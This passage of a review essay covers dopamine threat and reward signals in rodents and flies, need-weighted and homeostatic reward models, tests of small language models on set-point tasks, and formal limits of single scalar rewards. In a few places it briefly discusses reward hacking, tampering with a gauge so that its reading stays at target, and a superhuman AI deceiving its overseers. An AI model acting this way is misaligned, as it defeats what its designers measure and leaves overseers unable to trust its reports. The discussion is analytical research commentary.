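The decline in dopamine might cause the return to the water, or it might only accompany it. Tsutsui-Kimura's group, now at Hokkaido University, tested this with a simpler task (*Beyond threat lies the reward*, Hokkaido University, 2026). Mice smelled three odours, one followed by water, one by an air puff and one by nothing. At first they learned to blink at the odour that predicted the puff. With repetition they blinked less, the dopamine response to the puff declined, and they began to lick in anticipation of water.

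The researchers then used light to prevent the decline in some of the mice. These mice took longer to get used to the puff and were worse at learning about the water. According to the supplement to Tsuruga, Tajika and colleagues' preprint, *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, there were seven stimulated mice and 11 controls, and the stimulation affected the response to the puff more clearly than the response to the odour that predicted it.

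In this experiment, water and air puffs came on separate trials, so the mice never had to risk an air puff to get water. A persistent threat signal still interfered with learning about reward. Hokkaido University attributes this to competition for attention. Whatever the mechanism, a threat signal can impair learning even when there is nothing to avoid.

The ventral striatum, which the classic account links to reward, also helps mice avoid threats. The preprint *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum ...* (Green, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used the monster task again. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum made mice worse at pursuing distant water, as expected. It also made them worse at avoiding the monster, much as damage to the tail's dopamine supply did.

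Recordings from both regions at once suggest why. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast the mouse approached its current goal, whether water or shelter. This looks like an ordinary prediction error for places and resembles the trajectory errors that Howe's laboratory reported. Dopamine in the tail depended on how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing. The researchers conclude that the ventral striatum helps the animal navigate to its goal, while the tail helps it react to what is in front of it. Safety may be something like a reward to a mouse running for shelter. Two dopamine signals with different content can thus support the same behaviour, so calling one the reward channel and the other the safety channel would be too simple.

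### Threat, salience or movement

Researchers still disagree about what dopamine in the tail of the striatum represents. In 2017, Menegas and colleagues argued that it signals salience, based partly on its response to water. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida later reported that this response shrank when a masking sound covered the noise of water delivery, so the mice had probably reacted mostly to the noise.

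"Salience" can mean *physical* salience, which is how loud, large or sudden a stimulus is, or *motivational* salience, which is how important it is to the animal, whether good or bad. Physical salience fits the data on the tail of the striatum better, because the tail responds little to reward. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues recorded dopamine across the striatum in 66 mice with their heads held still, and it rose with the loudness of a tone only in the tail.

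In *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, a commentary on the 2018 experiments, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) also conclude that the signal follows novelty and intensity rather than unpleasantness itself. They point out that a loud noise or a rush of air often means a predator is close, whereas a bitter taste doesn't call for immediate escape. On this view, the salience and threat accounts are compatible because physical salience triggers the signal and the signal teaches avoidance.

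Salience alone cannot explain the results in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit ...* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025). Mice heard a tone followed by a foot shock, five times. At first, dopamine in the tail rose at the shock but not at the tone. By the fifth pairing, the response to the shock had shrunk and a response to the tone had appeared, much as dopamine responses move from juice to the light that predicts it. In other mice, which received the same tones and shocks at separate times, the response to the tone did not grow significantly. Mice without dopamine input to the tail froze less at the tone but could still learn that a cue predicted reward. As in the air-puff experiments, dopamine did not respond when an expected shock did not come.

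Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, also favour unpleasantness as the explanation. Mice spent 55.5 per cent of their time in one of two compartments when it was quiet, but only 31.1 per cent when entering it set off a noise. In other mice, noise raised dopamine in the tail and lowered it in the nucleus accumbens. If dopamine signalled only that the noise deserved attention, it would probably not have changed in opposite directions in the two regions. However, in six of the 15 mice with accumbens recordings, dopamine there rose briefly at the first burst of noise, which may have been because the noise was new.

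These results are hard to reconcile with those of Greenstreet and colleagues, who found that the tail signal followed turns rather than sounds. The signal showed no significant response even to unfamiliar white noise played while mice explored an open arena. A mouse that flees from a monster also turns, so part of the apparent threat response may reflect movement. But movement can't easily explain why dopamine rises with loudness in a mouse whose head cannot move.

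The stimulation experiments also conflict. Stimulating the dopamine input to the tail of the striatum at the time of the outcome drove Menegas's mice away from the port but did not change the later choices of Greenstreet's mice. Here too, the two labs may have stimulated different mixtures of neurons.

*Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* (2023) supports a position somewhere between the two. Activating brainstem neurons that inhibit dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra made mice slower to start and carry out actions that earned a reward. The mice also often failed to act on a cue that warned of a shock, and they retreated less from a new object, but their escape from the shock itself did not change. The paper concludes that the inhibition blocks actions driven by the value of an outcome, whether good or bad. But the inhibition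 affected a broader set of dopamine neurons than those that supply the tail, so this result can't establish what the tail's own signal means.

On balance, there is good evidence that dopamine in the tail helps animals learn to avoid some threats, because destroying or stimulating the neurons changes avoidance in the expected direction in several tasks. But the evidence that it represents only threat is poor. A region can contain both a threat signal and an action signal, and an experiment without threats would reveal only the action signal.

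### When reward or need wins

The tail of the striatum is well placed to react quickly because it receives visual and auditory signals directly from sensory areas, and its output reaches parts of the brain that can trigger avoidance at once. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that it may work as a "first responder" that vetoes other behaviour while slower circuits calculate value. But responding first need not give it permanent priority. In their experiment, most mice drank despite the small toy, and the large monster lost much of its effect within three sessions.

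Hunger can also change which need comes first. *A Neural circuit for the suppression of pain* (Alhadeff, Su and Betley, 2018) found that hungry mice responded less to lasting inflammatory pain but responded to acute pain as usual. Activating hunger neurons also reduced inflammatory pain, and activating their pathway to the parabrachial nucleus, a pain relay in the brainstem, worked as well as painkillers. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Being Hungry Shuts Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, Alhadeff explained that an injured animal must still be able to look for food. The difference between the two kinds of pain would make sense if acute pain helps the animal prevent damage, while inflammatory pain mainly encourages rest.

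*The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found a similar division. An injection of formalin causes immediate pain and then, after a pause, a second phase linked to inflammation. A 24-hour fast reduced only the second phase. But the effect persisted after two hours of feeding, and eating calorie-free agar also reduced pain, so the current need for energy can't fully explain the relief.

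Pain can suppress hunger too. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that mice ate less often and worked less hard for food when pain-sensitive neurons projecting from the parabrachial nucleus to the hypothalamus were activated. These neurons were distinct from a neighbouring group that signals danger. Later work from the University of Pennsylvania, described in Neuroscience News, found that fear and thirst, like hunger, reduce long-term pain through one group of brainstem neurons. No single priority ranking of hunger, pain and fear fits all these results.

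Starvation also makes animals take more risks. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* (2024) describes how food deprivation lowers fear and anxiety, so that animals forage in places where they could be killed. The discussion around *Need-based prioritization of behavior* likewise lists threat detection among the functions that hunger suppresses. Hunger may therefore weaken an animal's response to danger as well as give it a stronger reason to accept that danger.

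Reward signals can also override punishment as it happens. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023) taught starved fruit flies that an odour predicted sugar. The flies then chose between that odour, now paired with 90-volt shocks, and another odour without shocks. The longer the test lasted, up to a minute, the more they avoided the shocks. For other flies, the researchers replaced the sugar with artificial activation of reward-signalling dopamine neurons, and about half of these flies kept approaching the odour however long the test lasted. Activating a smaller set of these neurons during training made flies persist for two minutes, even when well fed.

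Jovanoski and colleagues traced the flies' persistence to antagonism between the dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment. A strong signal in one channel can weaken the other, so the artificial reward did more than outweigh the shocks. The mice that kept pressing a lever for dopamine despite foot shocks behaved similarly. These experiments show that a separate punishment signal doesn't guarantee that an animal will stop, but they don't show that ordinary rewards override pain, and the flies trained with sugar gave up.

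### A weight that habituates

Several rules could make an animal avoid a monster at first sight. Let R be the pull of the reward, T the strength of the threat signal and w a weight that grows with the animal's need.

- **Veto:** any T above zero stops the approach, however large R is.
- **Threshold:** the animal stops whenever T exceeds a fixed level, again whatever R is.
- **Weight:** the animal approaches if w × R is greater than T.
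- **Habituating alarm:** T falls each time the animal meets the threat without harm.

A permanent veto doesn't fit the monster experiments, since the mice recognised the small toy as something to hurry away from but drank anyway. A threshold could explain the effect of the monster's size. To tell a threshold from a weight, researchers would need to vary the reward while keeping the threat the same, but Tsutsui-Kimura's team always offered 10 microlitres of water. The hunger experiments favour a weight, though they mostly involve other circuits and other kinds of harm.

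A weight on reward combined with a habituating alarm fits most of the findings. Suppose an animal approaches when the reward R multiplied by its weight w exceeds the alarm T. With invented numbers, let R be 5, let w be 1, and let T start at 10 and fall by a fifth after each harmless encounter. The animal first approaches on the fifth encounter, when T has fallen to 4.1. If thirst raises w to 1.4, it approaches on the third, when T is 6.4 and w × R is 7. In the mouse, some of the change comes from D2 neurons, which became more active as the animals learned to drink near the monster. The brain therefore seems both to reduce the alarm and to learn to act against it.

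Reactions to immediate harm are less flexible. Hunger did not change acute pain responses, and mice kept escaping quickly from the monster after they had begun to drink near it. These reactions may be closer to a fixed priority, although the flies and rodents that endured shocks show that this priority can fail.

Nobody in these studies built an AI system this way, so the benefits and drawbacks for AI design can only be inferred by analogy. The main attraction is that an agent with a separate threat critic could treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous before anything went wrong. It could also forget real dangers slowly. In the mice, removing the threat signal left water-seeking intact when there was no monster, which suggests that a designer could adjust one system without retraining the other. However, the ventral striatum's role in avoidance and the interference with reward learning in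 the Hokkaido experiment suggest that the two systems are not fully separate.

The designer would also get an alarm that responds more to conspicuous events than to harmful ones. Deleting the only copy of a file may be no more conspicuous than saving it. Habituation is also a problem when disasters are rare. The mice were right to relax, because the monster never hurt them. But if an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent has about a 95 per cent chance of taking it 50 times without one. By then its alarm could have faded, even though the action is still as risky as it was at the start.

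A large enough reward can also override a weighted threat signal, and reward hacking is most worrying when an agent is under strong pressure to score well. A designer who wants a limit that no amount of reward can override would have to build one, with a hard constraint or a strict order of priorities, because the animal data don't show such a limit.

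## Weighting several values by current need

A thirsty mouse tolerates more alarm to reach water because its need increases the weight on the reward. A change in need can also make an animal seek something it has learned to avoid, as in the standard demonstration with salt.

### The salt experiment

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats saw one of two levers slide out of a wall. The experimenters put sugar solution into the rat's mouth after one lever appeared, and extremely unpleasant salt water after the other. Once the rats had learned what followed each lever, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state these rats had never experienced. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it immediately, before tasting any salt in their new state.

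*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier tests with similar results. Salt-deprived rats sought out and drank a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained salt and even if they had never tasted salt while deprived.

A rat that stored a single learned value for each lever could not do this. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1. The injection changes how good salt would be for the rat, but temporal-difference learning changes a stored value only after an error. No error occurs until the rat tastes the salt, so until then the value stays at −1 and the rat should keep away. Adding the rat's bodily state to the description of the situation doesn't help, because the rat has never seen the lever while salt-deprived.

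If a rat knew that the lever led to salt and that it now needed salt, it could plan what to do. Millidge and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that a simpler mechanism might be enough, since even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs.

### One value for each need

In the Reward Bases model, the animal keeps a separate reward channel for each thing it needs, such as food, water or salt. The total reward is a weighted sum:

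r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the amount of one kind of reward and mᵢ is how much the animal currently wants it. This is an ordinary scalarisation, but the animal doesn't apply it before learning. It learns a separate value for each channel, using a separate error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The weights come in only when the animal has to choose:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

This works because a value is an expected sum of discounted rewards. If the weights stay constant, each mᵢ multiplies every term in its own channel's sum and factors out, leaving mᵢVᵢ. For fixed needs, the model therefore learns the same total value as standard temporal-difference learning.

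In the salt experiment, the rat would learn that the lever predicts, say, 1 unit of salt. The weight on salt is normally −1, so the lever is worth −1, but after the injection both become +1. Millidge and colleagues suggest that each weight could be proportional to the body's ideal level of a substance minus its current level, so the weight on salt would be negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little.

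The same mechanism can reverse a choice between food and water. Suppose a rat has learned the values below for two paths. A meal reduces the weight on food from 1 to 0.3, while the weight on water stays at 1 because the rat is just as thirsty as before.

| Path | Food value | Water value | Total before the meal | Total after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

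The rat prefers the left path before the meal and the right path after it, although none of the four learned values has changed. A rat that had learned only the totals while hungry would keep going left after the meal until it relearned them from new experience. An older model of this kind learns several values but has the same problem, because it multiplies each reward by the animal's need during learning rather than when the animal chooses.

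Millidge and colleagues also simulated an agent in a room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, the Reward Bases agent adapted much faster than a standard learner, though it still needed some retraining. It did about as well as an agent that learned how often it would visit each square from every other square, but stored only 108 numbers, compared with that agent's 1,296.

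### Evidence from dopamine neurons

If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published dataset that could test this. It contains recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a single monkey, made while the monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana.

Across neurons, the correlation between responses to the picture for the most juice and responses to the picture for the most banana was close to zero. These were the monkey's two favourite rewards, so neurons that responded strongly to one picture should also have responded strongly to the other if every neuron carried the same reward prediction error. In seven of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as its value. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced as many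 as seven such neurons. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors, but a simulated circuit could still learn separate values from such mixtures.

This is modest evidence for separate errors, and it doesn't test the weighting, because the experimenters did not change the monkey's needs. The neurons were also responding to picture cues, not to the rewards themselves, and the feature-specific model, in which many neurons share one reward, also predicts varied responses to cues. That model has more difficulty explaining a study that Millidge and colleagues cite, in which food and water delivered directly into the stomach raised activity in separate groups of dopamine neurons.

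Other experiments did change the animals' needs. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, when rats were not short of salt, its taste lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its resting level. After salt depletion, it produced larger peaks than the researchers had previously seen for sugar. In another experiment, which Millidge and colleagues modelled, rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. The lever for that reward then produced a smaller dopamine response on the first trial, before the rats had received the reward again. To reproduce this, the model has to multiply both the values and the errors by need.

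The results in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) fit less well. The researchers trained rats to expect a food pellet after a tone, then let them fill up on either the same pellets or their usual chow. Either meal immediately reduced the dopamine response to the tone. A single weight for food could explain that, but it should also have reduced the response to the pellet itself, and that response did not fall. The response to the tone also recovered quickly once the tone and pellet were paired again, even though the rats had eaten.

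### Where the weighted sum goes wrong

Each Vᵢ predicts what will happen if the animal keeps behaving as it did while learning. The weighted sum is exact only for that behaviour, and a change in need may call for different behaviour.

Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, with 1 unit of food on the left and 1 unit of water on the right. A puddle near the entrance is worth 0.3 units of water. Let γ be 1. A rat that learned its values while hungry always turned left, so for this rat the corridor is worth 1 for food and 0 for water. When the rat is thirsty but no longer hungry, the weighted sum is 0 for the corridor and 0.3 for the puddle, so it goes to the puddle. It would have got 1 unit of water by walking down the corridor and turning right.

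Random exploration helps, because a rat that had turned each way half the time would value the corridor at 0.5 for water and choose it over the puddle. But if the puddle were worth 0.6, the rat would again make the wrong choice. In Millidge and colleagues' illustration of how the model adapts to new preferences, the agent had learned its values by moving at random, so their statement that the model instantly gives the *optimal* values for new needs is too strong. Methods based on successor features reduce the problem by comparing several policies under the new weights.

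The sum also assumes that the weights will not change. A hungry animal that expects to find ten meals would value the tenth as highly as the first, although it would be full by then. The model can reweight only the channels it already has. If the rats had not kept track of salt separately while they disliked it, they would have had nothing to reweight when they needed it.

### Reward as a return to a set point

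One way to stop the tenth meal counting as much as the first is to make reward depend on how far the body is from its ideal state. In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, a reward is an outcome that meets a bodily need. Each internal quantity has a *set point*, or ideal level, and the *drive*, D, measures the distance between the body's current state, H, and its set points. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

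r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The distance measure is adjustable. A simple choice is to square each deviation and add up the results. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, uses a drive with two free parameters that control its curve.

Suppose the set points for food and water are both 10, and each portion of either adds 2. An animal with food at 4 and water at its set point has a drive of (10 − 4)², or 36. One portion of food raises the food level to 6 and lowers the drive to 16, which gives a reward of 20. The second portion gives a reward of only 12, and the third, which brings food to its set point, gives 4. A fourth portion would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −4.

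Suppose food is at 8 and water at 4. A portion of food gives a reward of 4 and a portion of water gives 20, so the animal drinks. After two drinks both levels are at 8, and the next portion of either gives the same reward. But with a fixed weighted sum, if food were slightly more rewarding per portion than water, the animal would have no reason to switch to water.

This balance depends on squaring the distance from the set point, which makes each portion earn less than the one before. If the drive were the plain distance, every portion would earn 2 until the animal reached the set point, and it could fill up completely on food before drinking at all.

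Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks this kind of reward also keeps its body stable. The main step is short. Adding up the discounted rewards from a starting drive D₀ gives:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so an animal can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives small. An animal at its set points cannot increase this total by starving itself and then eating, because the loss comes first and discounting reduces the value of the later gain.

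For small portions, the squared drive gives a reward of about 2(h* − h)K for each need, where h* is the set point, h is the current level and K is the portion size. This matches the reward in the Reward Bases model if each need's weight is proportional to its shortfall. But as Millidge and colleagues point out, the homeostatic model learns only one overall value. It can explain why salt becomes rewarding to a deprived rat, but not why the rat approaches the lever before tasting any. A learner would need both set points and separate values to show both effects.

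### Tests on AI systems

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow objectives of this kind. It put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, through simple text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At each step the model saw the current levels, chose how much to consume and received a reward as text.

Both models largely succeeded with one set point, but with two they often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource. The two needs were independent and supplies were unlimited, so meeting one did not require neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the level of the first resource close to its target of 100 but consumed more and more of the second, whose level ended 10,978 units above the same target.

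Another task had no set points. The model collected two resources, and the reward for each diminished as it collected more of that resource. It could harvest ten units per step across both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku initially divided its harvest, then took only the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that telling the models to balance the two resources helped considerably but did not eliminate the failures. Some runs succeeded throughout, but models that went wrong usually did not recover.

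Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. The comparison is questionable, because overconsumption made the rewards worse. In the run that ended 10,978 units over, GPT-4o mini mostly raised its consumption by exactly five each time, from 15 to 325. That looks more like a model continuing a number pattern in its own earlier answers than one pursuing a goal, and the researchers list this among their possible explanations. They chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and published no overall failure rates. They also did not train any model on these rewards, so their suggestion that training with diminishing returns would help is untested.

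A companion project, *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), did train agents, using three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in a small grid world for about a million steps per agent. When more food was always better, the best agents scored about 19.9, matching a set of handwritten rules. When the agents had to keep food near a set point, they scored between −73 and −93. Moving at random scored −91, while the handwritten rules scored 8.2, so the task was possible. GPT-4o mini scored −93 in a single trial. Better algorithms might succeed, but these results show that writing a set point into the task doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to stay near it.

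### What set points can and cannot prevent

A set point removes an agent's incentive to accumulate a quantity forever, provided the agent has learned its objectives correctly. Diminishing returns are weaker because they encourage the agent to spread its effort across objectives but never remove the incentive to accumulate more. A single objective without a limit, such as money, can therefore keep an agent accumulating even if its other objectives are limited.

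A badly chosen set point can cause extreme behaviour. Suppose a designer sets a target of 1,000 for something that can never exceed 100. With squared distances, the shortfall is always at least 900, so another unit is worth about 1,800. If the agent is also 6 units short of something else, a unit of that is worth only about 12. The agent would almost entirely neglect the second need while pursuing a target it can't reach.

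An agent that is 99 per cent sure it has reached its target can still gain by becoming 99.9 per cent sure, so it might use many resources on checks and safeguards. A penalty on effort or resource use would limit this, but the designer would have to include it.

Pihlakas argues that many objectives with curved rewards should make it impossible to game the scoring in his benchmarks. That can be true only if the scores measure the right things. An agent that can tamper with a gauge can keep its reading at the set point whatever happens to the quantity it measures. In CoastRunners, a target score would have stopped the boat from circling the lagoon once it had enough points, but would not have made the boat finish the race.

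## What a single reward number can and cannot express

Reward Bases and the homeostatic model both reduce an animal's needs to one number. If one number is enough to choose an action, it might also be enough to specify everything an agent should want. AI researchers disagree about this, though mathematical results have now settled part of the disagreement.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate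 problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned these skills together because each helped it win.

This proposal allows for many signals inside the agent. Silver and colleagues expect a capable agent to learn from information other than reward, such as predictions of what it will observe, so the variety of dopamine signals is not evidence against their proposal. They also think one number can represent both a weighted combination of objectives and an aversion to risk.

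Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough*, partly on biological grounds. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but animals pursue several goals, such as getting food, water, sex and company and avoiding pain. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The brain may convert these needs into a common currency, but their relative weights change as the animal gets hungrier or thirstier.

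Having many needs doesn't rule out a single reward, however. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also doubt that one number can capture biological goals, but they concede that "multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis". A fixed drive function can combine the needs, as Keramati and Gutkin's does, and the relative value of food and water can still change if the state includes the animal's hunger and thirst.

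Hamidi and Deacon think the real obstacle to using a single reward is that bodily quantities have lethal limits, so a drive is a condition to satisfy rather than something to maximise. But a single number can represent a lethal limit, because death ends all future reward. Their argument works better for a limit on *average* risk, which no single reward can express in general, as we'll see. They also cite the feature-specific errors of dopamine neurons in support of separate objectives, although in that model all the errors help predict one reward.

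The safety argument begins with an example from Silver and colleagues. An agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects, and to collect more it learns to use vehicles, persuade people and even build a company. They use the example to illustrate how much ability a trivial goal could produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare the example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

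A vector of rewards would be as dangerous as a single reward if it had no channel for the things the agent destroys. A designer can also subtract a penalty for harm from a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues' better point is that people are unlikely to get the trade-offs right at the first attempt. With separate channels, they can see which trade-off is wrong and change it. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks the objectives separately could recognise that it doesn't know which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down. Vamplew and colleagues admit, however, that a superhuman AI might deceive the people overseeing it.

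### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a lorry delivers food to two villages, and each day is one episode. The reward has a channel for each village, measured in tonnes, and the lorry can follow three policies.

| Policy | Village 1 | Village 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

B delivers less in total because the lorry spends part of the day driving between the villages, but neither A nor C is better than B for both villages. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative does at least as well in every channel and better in at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are on it.

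A weighted sum gives A a score of 10w₁, C a score of 10w₂ and B a score of 4w₁ + 4w₂. The better of A and C scores at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than B's score for any positive weights, so B never scores highest. With equal weights of 0.5, for example, A and C score 5 and B scores 4. On a graph, B lies in a dip in the front, below the straight line from A to C. A policy in such a dip never has the highest weighted sum.

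A designer who doesn't want either village to go hungry could score each day by the amount the worse-off village receives, min(x, y). A and C then score 0, and B scores 4.

Now suppose the driver tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C. Each village gets 5 tonnes on average, but every day one of them gets nothing. Whether this is better than B depends on when the designer applies the minimum. Let v be the list of totals for a day and u the *utility function* that turns v into a score.

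- **Expected utility of returns, E[u(v)]:** score each day, then average the scores. The coin flip scores 0, so B is better.
- **Utility of expected returns, u(E[v]):** average the deliveries, then score the averages. The coin flip scores min(5, 5) = 5, so it beats B.

The designer should score each day separately if the food spoils overnight, but the averages matter more if the villages can store it. If the designer scores the averages, the coin flip removes B from the Pareto front, because it gives each village an average of 5 and B gives each only 4. With a weighted sum, scoring each day and scoring the averages always give the same result.

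A single reward can express the daily score if the designer gives the agent min(x, y) at the end of each day, although this requires a record of the day's deliveries. Applying the minimum at every step would fail because each delivery goes to only one village, so the minimum would be 0 every time. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem for non-linear utilities in general.

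No single reward can express the score on averages, however much the agent remembers. Under any such reward, the coin flip earns the average of what A and C earn, so it can't earn more than both. But when scored on averages, the coin flip gets 5, while A and C each get 0.

### When a single reward exists

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward. It concerns which goals a reward can represent, whereas Silver and colleagues' proposal concerns the abilities an agent gains by pursuing a reward.

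In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, its histories are at least as good. They also let the discount factor vary from step to step. Under these assumptions, a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

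| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if they tie | Treating justice and mercy as incomparable |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't change which is better | Maximising the worse-off village's average |
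| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as a middling one | Giving safety absolute priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor | Always moving in one direction, whichever it is |

When all five hold, the utility of a history has a familiar form:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

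Here t is the first step and h is everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker.

If only the first four axioms hold, a single reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in utility from that step. Handling a violation of the fifth axiom therefore requires more memory rather than more reward channels.

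The lorry example shows how a goal can break independence. Judged by average deliveries, B is better than A because the worse-off village gets 4 tonnes instead of 0. If a coin toss chooses between A and C, the average deliveries are (5, 5), and if it chooses between B and C, they are (2, 7). The mixture containing A is now better, because the worse-off village gets 5 tonnes instead of 2. Bowling and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

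They infer that such aims don't always fit their definition of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead argues that designers should ask whether the axioms suit their goal, because writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey them.

There is a good case for independence, since someone who prefers an apple to a banana shouldn't change their mind because a coin toss might give them chocolate instead of either. Whether the lorry is a real exception depends largely on where an episode ends. If an episode lasted a season, the food in each village's store would be part of the outcome. The designer could then score the season's totals with a single reward, and the lorry could alternate between A and C.

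### Goals that depend on the past

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives simple examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but may choose which, so the acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. If a reward made all four optimal, every direction would be an optimal move from every square, so a zigzag would be optimal too.

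They also devised an efficient test that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

These results assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a state the designer cannot change. If the state of the grid also recorded the agent's first move, the designer could reward the agent for repeating it, and one number would be enough. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them, which is a more troubling result for *goal robustness*.

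Caution about risk also depends on the past. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50 per cent chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists describe this preference with a utility curve that flattens out as wealth rises. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a new Markov reward can't bend an agent's total reward into such a curve if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward has to rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions correctly. Under those conditions, the new reward can only add a constant to the total or multiply it by a positive constant.

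Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward does not account for. Silver and colleagues' statement that a single reward can represent risk aversion is therefore true only if the state contains the running total or something equivalent. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to a 2025 extension by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds such a record, so that it can express goals such as keeping the total within a given range.

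Another of Skalse and Abate's examples is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward depends on what happens, not on what the agent could have done. In a known environment, the designer could penalise every state from which the agent can't return, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Adding reward channels alone wouldn't help, because each would still score only what happens.

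### Trade-offs and strict priorities

Skalse and Abate also considered rules that rank policies by their expected returns in each channel. They proved that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the channels does too. Apart from special cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximising the worst channel, counting how many targets a policy meets, or ranking the channels in strict order of priority. The result resembles John Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

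Their standard is demanding, since the reward must rank *all* policies correctly, not just put the best one first. Their reason is that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. In an earlier version of their work, with the blunter title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, they disagree with Bowling and colleagues less about the mathematics than about which preferences count as goals.

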